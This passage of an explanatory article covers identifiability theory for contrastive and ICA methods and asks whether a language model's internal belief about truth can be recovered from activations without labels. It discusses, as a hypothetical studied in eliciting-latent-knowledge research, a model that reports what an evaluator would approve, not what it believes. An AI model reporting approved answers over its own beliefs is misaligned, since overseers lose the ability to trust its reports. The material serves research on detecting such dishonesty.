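# Contrastive Identifiability Theory and Whether a Language Model's Belief About Truth Can Be Recovered Without Labels

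## What identifiability means, and what a model's belief would be

A statistical model with hidden parts is identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to determine those parts. Contrastive identifiability theory applies this idea to machine-learning methods that learn without labels, by comparing observations with one another. Its theorems state when these methods recover the hidden causes of the data, and how much ambiguity remains even then.

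Researchers developed most of the theory while studying signals and images. It bears on language models because a model may compute internally whether a sentence is true and still output something else. Using labels to recover that internal result is difficult because the most important questions are often ones to which nobody has a trusted answer. A method that needs no labels would avoid this problem, provided that what it finds is the model's belief.

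The theory describes each observation x as the output of an unknown *mixing function* f applied to unobserved *latent factors* z, so x = f(z). For a photograph, the factors might be an object's shape, its position and the lighting, and f is the process that turns the scene into pixels. An *encoder* g is a learned function that maps x to a representation g(x) and is meant to undo f.

### Two models, one distribution

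Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition. Let θ stand for everything unknown in a model, and P_θ for the distribution of observations that it produces. The model is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

If two different settings produce exactly the same distribution, no amount of data can tell them apart. One of their examples is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 4. A million flips would give a precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine μ or σ.

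A hidden yes/no variable has a simpler ambiguity. Suppose that 30% of patients have an infection, and that each patient takes three tests whose errors are unrelated. Each test comes out positive for 90% of the infected and 20% of the healthy. A statistician sees only the test results. If the names are swapped, 70% of patients are "infected", and each test comes out positive for 20% of the "infected" and 90% of the "healthy". Either way, 41% of results on any one test are positive, and every combination of results has the same frequency. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) discusses this "label swapping" and builds on a theorem by the psychometrician Joseph Kruskal. Outside a negligible set of exceptional cases, three such tests determine everything about two hidden groups except which name belongs to which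 group, and one patient of known health would settle that.

Strict identifiability is therefore usually too strong a requirement, and theorists instead require *identifiability up to a class of maps*, which means that any two solutions that fit the data perfectly differ only by a map from that class. In the infection example, the class contains one swap. In classical factor analysis with bell-curve factors, it contains every rotation, because a round cloud of points looks the same from all sides. Whether a class is small enough depends on the use. A statistician can tolerate a swap of two names, but a map that blends factors destroys their meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this problem for research on the internals of language models. They note that, without further assumptions, one can apply any invertible map to the coordinates of a learned representation,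 undo it at the next step, and get exactly the same score. A coordinate that tracked speech in one solution may track a blend of speech and music in another.

Identifiability, as Allman and colleagues describe it, starts from hypothetical exact knowledge of the distribution, which no one has in practice. *Estimation* is what people do with finite data and imperfect training. Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, list what the guarantee for one well-known family of neural networks assumes: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, and an optimizer that finds the global best. A model can therefore be identifiable and still come out wrong in practice, so a failed run doesn't refute identifiability. Getting the same answer on every run doesn't prove it either. When Willetts and Paige retrained several kinds of network from different random starts, networks without any guarantee gave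 representations about as repeatable as networks that had one.

### Activations, probes and the missing sign

In a language model, the observations are *activations*, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer and each position in a text. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the idea with a toy model with two numbers per activation, so that each sentence can be plotted as a point in the plane. If the true sentences gather on one side and the false ones on the other, an arrow from the false side to the true side is a "truth direction", and a linear probe measures how far along the arrow a point lies. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the probe works in the same way.

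Finding such an arrow is routine with labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) look for it without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to assign confident probabilities that sum to one to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. If a probe does this perfectly, so does a second probe that replaces each probability p with 1 − p, because the pairs still sum to one and the probabilities are just as confident. The second probe's arrow points the opposite way, and the names "true" and "false" are swapped, just like "infected" and "healthy". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues use whichever naming gives the higher accuracy.

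They also propose a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a falsehood. The group that receives the joined statement is the false one. This works in principle if the model can evaluate such compounds, but it determines only which group to call true. If the probe has found the opinions of a character in the text who reasons consistently, those opinions pass the same test. They are an example of a *truth-like feature*, one that obeys the same consistency rules as truth.

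### Positive pairs and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive methods learn from *positive pairs*, which are pairs of observations related by a known rule, such as two crops of one photograph. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models both members of a pair as outputs of the same mixing function, applied to latent factors that agree in some respects and may differ in others. Training pulls the representations of a positive pair together. This alone would reward an encoder that maps everything to one point, so training also pushes the representations of unrelated observations apart.

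The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It amounts to a multiple-choice test. The encoder receives an observation x and N candidates, of which one, x⁺, is the true partner and the others are random draws, and its score depends on the probability it gives to the right candidate:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g(x),\,g(x^{+}))/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g(x),\,g(x_j))/\tau\}}\right]$$

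Here sim is a measure of similarity, often the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. An encoder that maps everything to one point gives each candidate probability 1/N and has a loss of log N, about 2.08 for eight candidates. To get a lower loss, it has to represent something shared by paired inputs but not by unpaired ones.

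The best possible scoring function estimates how many times likelier a candidate is as the partner of x than as a random draw. Perfect training thus fixes a definite quantity of the data distribution, which a proof can use. But the formula contains the encoder only through cosine similarities, and rotating all the representations together or reversing all their signs leaves these unchanged. With this similarity, InfoNCE by itself can determine a representation at best up to a rotation, and the sign is again undetermined.

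### Truth, belief and the approved answer

A truth probe might read any of three things, which usually agree. *Truth* is what is the case. The model's *belief* is what the model takes to be the case. The *approved answer* is what a human or other evaluator would accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows. It defines an answer as truthful if it matches the actual value, and as honest if it is the value the system considers most probable. It calls a system that instead gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator".

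A belief can be wrong in two ways, which they illustrate with two honest football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and occasionally repeats their mistakes. The other has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call.

Another of their examples is a model that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer as evaluator. A small extension pulls all three answers apart. Ask how many bugs a program contains. There are two. The model has found one and missed the other. The engineer has found none and would approve the answer "zero". The question needs at least three possible answers, because with only "Yes" and "No" available two of the three must coincide. Split into yes/no questions, the same case looks like this:

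| Question | Truth | Model's belief | Approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program have at least one bug? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it have at least two? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it have at least three? | No | No | No |

A yes/no probe can therefore distinguish the three only over a set of questions that includes some on which they disagree. On easy programs, where the engineer and the model both find every bug, the columns would be identical. Checking for consistency doesn't help, because the answers in every column are logically coherent and reverse when the question is negated.

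### Whether there is one belief to recover

So far "the model's belief" has stood for a single latent factor, and it is disputed whether language models have one. Some philosophers understand belief in terms of an inner representation, others in terms of a pattern of behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein take the first approach for language models. Economists elicit human beliefs with bets and payments, but it is unclear how these would work on a language model, which can't collect winnings. However, researchers can inspect a model's internals.

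They set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* requires it to be mostly right where one expects the model to know the answer. *Coherence* requires it to respect negation, logical combination and paraphrase. *Uniformity* requires the same way of decoding it to work across subjects. *Use* requires the model to draw on it, in the role of a belief, when producing its output. Accuracy or coherence alone would admit representations that are not beliefs. Earlier probes that read truth with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. They also argue that "most Westerners believe this" has enough of the structure of truth to satisfy a coherence test. Use has to be tested separately because a probe can decode a property that plays no part in the model's computation, as Joshi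 and colleagues also stress.

Uniformity matters most for identifiability, because without it there may be no single factor to identify. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in the fact that the truth direction for plain statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. They accept that a model may have no representation that meets their conditions, in which case talk of its beliefs would be much less helpful. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements, read at layers 4 to 10, ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. (AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.) In the middle layers the reversal disappeared. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports five mutually perpendicular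 directions that each separated true from false well in every domain tested, and others that worked in one domain but dropped toward chance elsewhere. Models therefore seem to represent truth in both general and domain-specific ways, which makes it doubtful that there is a single truth direction.

Behavioral evidence is more favorable, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a statistical model with one hidden number per case could predict responses left out of the fitting. For the most capable language models, it ranked these responses correctly about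 80% to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence for one belief-like variable in short decisions with two possible states of the world, but it doesn't show whether the activations hold that variable in one place or in one form.

Their statistical model also needs an anchor, because if z is the hidden number, 1 − z would explain the decisions equally well with all the slopes reversed. Smolin and Wilder rule out the reversed version by tying z to the probability that the language model states, and by requiring every response to rise with z. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that the stated probability is the approved answer.

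A belief may belong more to a model together with a particular text than to the model alone. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason several times about the same case, roughly half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model wrote. Role-play complicates this further, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish a model that merely plays a persona from one that has adopted the persona's view.

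Suppose a language model has a belief b about each sentence in its context, and the activation is an unknown function of b and everything else the model represents. Suppose also that we train probes on an objective that uses no labels, with the exact distribution of activations and a perfect optimizer. Many probes may reach the best possible score. The belief is identifiable if all of them recover b, up to a swap of "true" and "false". If even one recovers the approved answer instead, more activations of the same kind won't rule it out.

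## Proofs from single observations: impossible alone, possible with side information

The simplest data to reason about are single observations, such as one activation per sentence, with no pairs and no record of the circumstances in which each one arose. The classical question of *independent component analysis* (ICA) is whether such data determine their hidden causes, or latent factors. In the standard example, several people talk at once at a party, and several microphones each record a mixture of the voices. ICA is designed to recover the separate voices by assuming that the latent factors, here the voices, are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

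For linear mixing, where each microphone records a weighted sum, assuming that the factors are independent is nearly enough to recover them. Suppose two independent factors each range evenly between −1 and 1, so that they fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, where a point at the far left or right must lie near the middle vertically. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, so the rotation can be detected. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that linear ICA recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale, provided that at most one of them follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

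### A rotation that leaves no trace

Two normal factors show what goes wrong otherwise. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

As in factor analysis, the cloud of points is round, so r₁ and r₂ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Even infinitely many observations would give no reason to prefer the two real factors to r₁ and r₂, although r₁ and r₂ are each an equal blend of those factors.

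If the mixing function may be nonlinear, every continuous distribution has this problem, because a method that the mathematician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s turns any continuous data into independent outputs, whatever produced the data. Suppose the observations are people's heights and weights. The first output is a person's percentile for height, and the second is their percentile for weight among people of exactly the same height. At every height, the second percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the first output doesn't help to predict the second. The two outputs are therefore independent, and together they still determine the height and weight. Starting with weight, and then taking the percentile for height among people of the same weight, gives a different pair of independent outputs that also determines both measurements. At most one of these pairs can be the true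 causes.

With more coordinates, the recipe continues in the same way. Output i is the percentile of coordinate i among observations that agree on all the earlier coordinates:

$$y_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_{i-1} = x_{i-1}).$$

The recipe can return exactly the rotated pair when applied to the two normal factors. Suppose the sensors record x₁ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ = z₁. The first output is the percentile of z₁ − z₂, which is also the percentile of r₁. Among observations with the same x₁, z₁ is normal with mean x₁/2 and variance 1/2. The second output is therefore the percentile of (z₁ − x₁/2)·√2, and this quantity equals r₂. As Gresele and colleagues point out, the recipe gives independent outputs even when the true factors were dependent, so independent outputs are not evidence that the true factors have been found.

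One can also apply any other smooth, invertible transformation to the observations before using the recipe, and each choice gives another solution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. Knowing the distribution of each factor doesn't help, because one can stretch each output separately to match the known distribution.

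### Locatello's theorem, and what it leaves open

Twenty years later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) restated the problem for neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers in that field aim for a *disentangled* representation, in which changing one latent factor changes only one coordinate. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns two or more independent factors z with a continuous density. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible maps m from the space of factors to itself such that m(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of m(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

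Such a map is easy to build from the rotation above. It replaces each factor by its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, rotates, and converts back. For two factors uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and a clockwise rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. If only the first factor rises to 0.9, its normal value becomes 1.28 and the rotation turns (1.28, 0) into (0.91, −0.91). Converting back gives (0.82, 0.18), so changing one factor has moved both new coordinates.

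If one model generates the observations from z, another can generate the same observations from the theorem's m(z) by first undoing m. A method that uses only the observations returns the same representation for both models, so that representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

A wrong solution can be partly right, which makes it harder to notice. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) applies a "swirl", taken from Hyvärinen and Pajunen, to a square of evenly spread points. Points more than 0.9 from the center stay put, and points inside that circle rotate about the center by an angle that grows as they get closer to it. The spread stays even because turning a thin ring in place doesn't change how densely points cover it. With the paper's plotted settings, the angle reaches about 186 degrees at the center,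 so both factors have nearly reversed signs there but are exactly right in the corners. One known case is enough to resolve a swap of two names, as with the infected and healthy patients, but it would not be enough to undo the swirl.

Locatello and colleagues point out that their result covers *arbitrary* generative models, and that real data may have structure a suitable method could exploit. The theorem shows that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data. The method must favor some solutions over others, and the data must be of a kind for which the favored solution is right. The theorem also assumes factors with a continuous density, which a yes/no factor doesn't have, so it is consistent with the result about three medical tests with unrelated errors. It applies only to single observations, so it leaves open what side information or paired observations could add.

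Ordinary training methods don't seem to supply the missing assumptions by luck. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six popular methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its random starting point and training settings than on the method. Some models separated them well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without the labels.

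One response is to restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that for two factors and a *conformal* (angle-preserving) mixing function, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. Gresele and colleagues propose a weaker restriction, that small changes to different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions. This rules out many of the known counterexamples, including a large class of Darmois's solutions, but Ghosh and colleagues, including four of the five researchers who proposed it, call it a first step and not yet a full identifiability result. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) calls the results of this approach "rather limited". It is also hard to see why the function that turns a language model's beliefs into its activations should preserve angles.

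### How a second condition exposes the rotation

The other response leaves the mixing function free and adds an *auxiliary variable* u, something observed alongside each data point that changes the distribution of the factors. In the example with two normal factors, suppose that u records which of several conditions held when a sensor took its reading, and that the conditions differ in the variances of z₁ and z₂. The covariance of the rotated pair is half the difference of the two variances, so it takes these values:

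| Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Covariance of z₁ and z₂ | Covariance of r₁ and r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the variances are 4 and 1, r₁ and r₂ each have variance 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6, so requiring the outputs to be independent in every condition now rules them out. But the change has to affect the factors differently. If both variances rose together from 1 to 4 and then to 9, the rotation would remain undetectable however many conditions there were.

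Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general theorem and a training method. They assume that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with as many factors as observed coordinates, and that the factors are independent once u is known:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, u).$$

Here q_i is the log-density of factor i in condition u. The factors may be correlated in the pooled data, as long as they are independent within each condition. The auxiliary variable might be the time of a recording, the previous observation in a series, the sound accompanying an image, or a class label. For a language model, one candidate is the context in which a sentence appears.

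An auxiliary variable computed from the observation itself does not make the factors identifiable. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁. Then z₁ = u − z₂, so the factors are completely dependent once u is known. Hyvärinen and colleagues also argue more generally that such a u adds nothing to the data, so if it worked, it would contradict Darmois's construction. This rules out, for example, clustering activations and using the cluster numbers as side information.

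### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

The training method is contrastive. It uses two collections of pairs. In the first, each observation x comes with its own u. In the second, a random shuffle has given each observation the u of some other one. A classifier learns to tell the two collections apart, and its score must have the form

$$R(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\big(g_i(x),\,u\big),$$

where g₁(x), …, g_n(x) are the outputs of the encoder and each ψ_i is another learned function. The important restriction is that each term uses only one output of the encoder. The classifier can combine the terms only by adding them up.

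With unlimited data and perfect training, the learned score equals log p(x | u) − log p(x), which measures how much more likely x is in condition u than overall. InfoNCE estimates the same kind of quantity.

The normal example shows why the restriction on the score forces the encoder to find the real factors. Compare the best score for an observation in the condition with variances 4 and 1 to its score in the condition with variances 1 and 1. The term log p(x) cancels. So does the effect of the mixing function, which stretches and squeezes space in the same way in both conditions. What remains is

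$$\tfrac{3}{8}\,z_1^2 - \log 2 \;=\; \tfrac{3}{16}\,(r_1^2 + r_2^2) + \tfrac{3}{8}\,r_1 r_2 - \log 2.$$

This is a function of z₁ alone when written in terms of the real factors, so an encoder that outputs z₁ and z₂ can produce it. Rewriting it in terms of the rotated pair introduces the product r₁r₂, which can't be written as a function of r₁ plus a function of r₂. A classifier that uses the rotated pair therefore gets a worse loss.

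The general proof looks for such products by taking derivatives. Write y for the outputs of the encoder, and z = v(y) for the unknown map from those outputs back to the true factors. The best score, in terms of y, satisfies

$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i,u) = \sum_i q_i\big(v_i(y),u\big) - \log p\big(v(y)\big).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to two different outputs, y_j and y_k. The left side becomes zero, because none of its terms contains both. For each condition u, this leaves

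$$\sum_i \left[\, q_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}\right] = c_{jk}(y),$$

where q_i′ and q_i″ are the first and second derivatives of q_i with respect to its factor. The right side, c_jk(y), is the same in every condition, so subtracting the equation for one reference condition removes it. At a fixed point y, the only unknowns left are the n products of first derivatives and the n second derivatives of v. That makes 2n unknowns, and each further condition gives one linear equation in them, with zero on the right. If 2n of these equations are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. In particular, no true factor can depend on two outputs at once.

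This explains the count in Hyvärinen and colleagues' *assumption of variability*. For every point there must be 2n + 1 values of u, one for reference and 2n others, such that the 2n differences in (q₁′, …, q_n′, q₁″, …, q_n″) are linearly independent. Two factors need five values, and a thousand need 2,001. The values must also change the factors in sufficiently different ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues single out this assumption as the one that is neither weak nor natural.

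If it holds, each output of the trained encoder is an invertible function of exactly one factor, though the order, units and direction of the factors remain unknown. The theorem makes the usual assumptions of infinite data and infinitely flexible networks, and it also requires the encoder to be constrained to be smooth and invertible.

### Simple distributions give a weaker result

The normal example doesn't satisfy the assumption of variability. For a normal factor with mean 0, the condition affects the log-density only through a single number that multiplies z², so the first and second derivatives are both proportional to that number. With two factors, the differences between conditions can therefore point in only two independent directions, but the assumption requires four.

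Hyvärinen and colleagues treat such cases separately. A factor is *conditionally exponential* of order k if u affects its log-density only through k numbers, each multiplying a fixed function of the factor:

$$\log p(z_i \mid u) = \log Q_i(z_i) - \log Z_i(u) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u).$$

If all the factors are of order 1, the assumption of variability can never hold. A different theorem then applies, which requires nk + 1 values of u for which the matrix of differences in the λs is invertible. Two normal factors with changing variances have n = 2 and k = 1, so three values of u are enough, for example ones that give variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4).

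The theorem guarantees less in return, because it recovers the functions T_ij only up to an unknown linear map. In the normal example, this gives two linear combinations of z₁² and z₂². Linear ICA can separate the squares, because they are independent and non-normal within any one condition. But we can't tell from a square of 9 whether the factor was 3 or −3. This is worse than not knowing whether a whole probe has "true" and "false" swapped, because the sign is unknown separately for each observation.

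Willetts and Paige restate a later theorem that gives a stronger guarantee when the factors' distributions change in richer ways. It applies to *variational autoencoders*, networks that learn to both encode and generate data. If each factor is of order 2 or more, as with a normal variable whose mean and variance both change, and the functions are smooth enough, the linear map can only shuffle the factors, not blend them. They also stress that all these guarantees depend on the choice of auxiliary variable. Factors that are independent at each moment in time may be dependent within each class of object, so different side information can lead to different unmixings of the same data.

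### How much data the method needs

The theorems so far assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first bound for this method with a finite number N of observations. They measure the blending that remains by the mixed second derivatives of v, which appear in the proof above. Leaving out constants, the expected squared size of these derivatives is at most about

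$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \nu\right)^{1/2}.$$

The number ν measures how far the best available network falls short of the ideal classifier, and more data does not reduce it. If ν were zero, the bound would shrink as N^(−1/4), so halving it would take sixteen times as much data. The number σ measures how far the differences between conditions are from being linearly dependent. If the conditions are nearly redundant, σ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless, even though the variability assumption holds exactly.

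Their measure cannot detect a rotation, because a rotation is linear and has no second derivatives. But the equations in their proof also contain products of first derivatives, which would reveal a rotation. In tests with two factors, five conditions and 5,000 or 10,000 observations, recovery improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, but worsened with much wider networks. This fits the bound, because a larger network reduces ν but needs more data.

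In April 2026 a second analysis claimed a faster rate. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, defines the error ε as one minus the average correlation between each factor and the output that matches it best. The paper's main theorem gives the number of observations needed to reach that error, with probability at least 1 − δ, as proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\Delta},$$

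where d is the number of factors and Δ measures how much the distribution of the factors differs between the two most similar conditions. Halving the error would then take only four times as much data, and a lower bound of the same form would mean that no method could do better.

The proof relies on Δ being above zero, which is not enough. The conditions with variances (1, 1) and (4, 4) differ, so Δ is positive, but every rotation fits them equally well. An encoder that returns the rotated pair has an average correlation of 0.71 with the real factors, an error of 0.29, however much data it gets. The formula can hold only where something like the assumption of variability also holds.

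Jiang's simulations don't support the prediction that error falls in proportion to N^(−0.5). Among the reported training set-ups, the steepest decline was N^(−0.0014), which is practically flat. Jiang reports that 5,000 observations of ten factors were enough for an error of 0.10 in one experiment, but reports errors between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same numbers of observations and factors and the same Δ. Jiang attributes the flat results to imperfect optimization, and points out that the error did fall when training began close to the true solution. But it fell only from 0.576 to 0.513 as the data grew from 500 to 10,000 observations, while the predicted rate would have reduced it to about 0.13. Lyu and Fu's slower rate is therefore the safer guide for now.

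### Conditions on factors that nobody observes

No proof of this kind can show that a given dataset meets its conditions, and sometimes it is unclear what a condition requires of the data. For example, one published theorem claimed to identify factors from single observations without an auxiliary variable. Ghosh and colleagues wrote a note about it, with their swirl as a counterexample. In response, an assumption was added to the theorem about how two alternative representations relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't tell what this assumption implied about the process that generated the data, or how far anyone could test it.

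The assumption of independence given u is clearer, and researchers can test it in one direction. If no encoder produces outputs that are independent in every condition, the assumption is false. Finding such an encoder doesn't prove the assumption true, as the normal example shows with the roles reversed. Suppose researchers want to recover r₁ and r₂, which are correlated in some conditions. The observations are the same as before, so training still favors z₁ and z₂, which are independent in every condition. These outputs pass the test, but they are blends of r₁ and r₂.

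For a language model, the factor we want to recover is the belief b. The theorem requires b to be independent, within each context, of everything else the activations encode, including the approved answer. But the belief and the approved answer agree on most questions, so they are correlated in most contexts, as r₁ and r₂ are whenever the variances differ. Even a perfectly trained encoder could therefore return outputs that are independent in every context without any of them being the belief.

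## Proofs from paired views: recovering what pairs share

Positive pairs are another kind of side information. Nobody needs to record a time or a context, only which observations belong together.

Theorists have proved two families of results about paired views. In the first, every factor can change between the two views in a pair, and training recovers all the factors up to a rotation. In the second, some factors never change, and training recovers those as a group and discards the rest. Only the second family allows the factors to depend on one another almost freely, as a model's belief and the approved answer do.

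### Every factor changes: recovery up to a rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, studied encoders trained with InfoNCE. Practitioners usually scale representations to length 1, so the paper assumes that the true factors also form a vector z of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The points are spread evenly over the sphere. The factors z⁺ of the partner follow a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve:

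$$p(z^{+} \mid z) = \frac{1}{C}\,\exp(\kappa\, z \cdot z^{+}).$$

The dot product z · z⁺ is the cosine of the angle between the two points, and κ sets how closely partners cluster. With κ = 2, the density at z is about 55 times the density at the opposite point of the sphere. The mixing function f can be any function that maps different points to different observations.

The proof is about the map h(z) = g(f(z)), where f turns the true factors z into an observation and the encoder g turns the observation into a representation. Nobody can compute h in practice, but we can prove which maps h are possible if g is perfect.

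The first step rewrites the loss. As the number of random candidates in InfoNCE grows, the average of their scores approaches an average over the whole sphere, and the fraction inside the logarithm becomes, up to a constant, a probability density:

$$q_h(z^{+} \mid z) = \frac{\exp\{h(z)\cdot h(z^{+})/\tau\}}{\int \exp\{h(z)\cdot h(z')/\tau\}\,dz'}.$$

The loss is then the *cross-entropy* between p and q_h, which is the average of −log q_h over true pairs, plus terms that don't depend on the encoder.

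The second step uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Setting q_h equal to p and taking logarithms gives

$$h(z)\cdot h(z^{+})/\tau = \kappa\, z\cdot z^{+} + \text{a term that depends only on } z.$$

If the temperature τ equals 1/κ, setting z⁺ = z shows that the extra term is zero. Therefore h(z) · h(z⁺) = z · z⁺, so the encoder preserves dot products. Since nobody knows κ in advance, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest letting the network learn the scale of its output.

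The third step shows that a map that preserves dot products must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Zimmermann and colleagues adapt a classical theorem about distance-preserving maps, but a shorter argument also works. Let e₁, …, e_N be the directions of the N coordinate axes. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the same is true of h(e₁), …, h(e_N). The coordinate of h(z) along h(e_i) is h(z) · h(e_i), which equals z · e_i, the i-th factor of z. Hence

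$$h(z) = z_1 h(e_1) + \dots + z_N h(e_N),$$

and this is a rotation or reflection of z.

If a model's belief were one of these factors, it would still lie along a direction in the representation. A linear probe trained with labels could find that direction, but without labels nothing would distinguish it from the others.

Zimmermann and colleagues extend the result from the sphere to convex regions such as boxes. There the density of a partner falls off exponentially with its distance from z, and the loss must measure similarity by the same distance. Training then recovers the factors up to an *affine* map, which is a linear map plus a shift. Some distances also rule out most rotations. For example, if the distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates, the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the origin, but a rotation by 45 degrees moves it to (0.71,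 0.71), at distance 1.41. A perfect encoder can't apply that rotation. In cases like this, only reorderings and sign reversals of the factors remain, so the belief would have its own coordinate. However, this requires knowing the right distance for factors that nobody has observed, and Zimmermann and colleagues concede that an exact match is unlikely on real data.

### What goes wrong when a factor never changes

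A von Mises–Fisher distribution gives every region of the sphere some chance of containing the partner, but most ways of making pairs rule some regions out. For example, cropping or recoloring a photograph of a dog never produces a cat. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) call the missing requirement a *diversity condition*. For almost every starting point z, any region with positive probability in the data as a whole must also have a positive probability of containing z's partner. They prove that when the condition fails because some factors stay fixed, a distorted map has a lower InfoNCE loss than every correct one.

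A globe shows how. Let u be the height of a point above the plane of the equator, from −1 at the south pole to 1 at the north pole, and let v be its two horizontal coordinates. Suppose that partners always have the same u, so that each point's partner lies somewhere on its circle of latitude. A circle has no area, so the diversity condition fails. With unlimited random candidates from the whole globe, the loss is, up to a constant,

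$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\cdot h(z^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\exp\{h(z)\cdot h(z')/\tau\}.$$

The first term is lower when partners are close together, and the second is lower when the points as a whole are spread out. Zaliaduonis and colleagues compare the correct maps with

$$h_\lambda(u,v) = \frac{(u,\ \lambda v)}{\lVert (u,\ \lambda v)\rVert},$$

where λ is slightly below 1. This map shrinks the horizontal coordinates and then scales the point back to length 1, which moves every point off the equator toward the nearer pole. Partners come closer together because circles of latitude are smaller near the poles. Take a point with u = 0.6 and a partner 60 degrees of longitude away. Their dot product is 0.68, and with λ = 0.9 it rises to 0.70.

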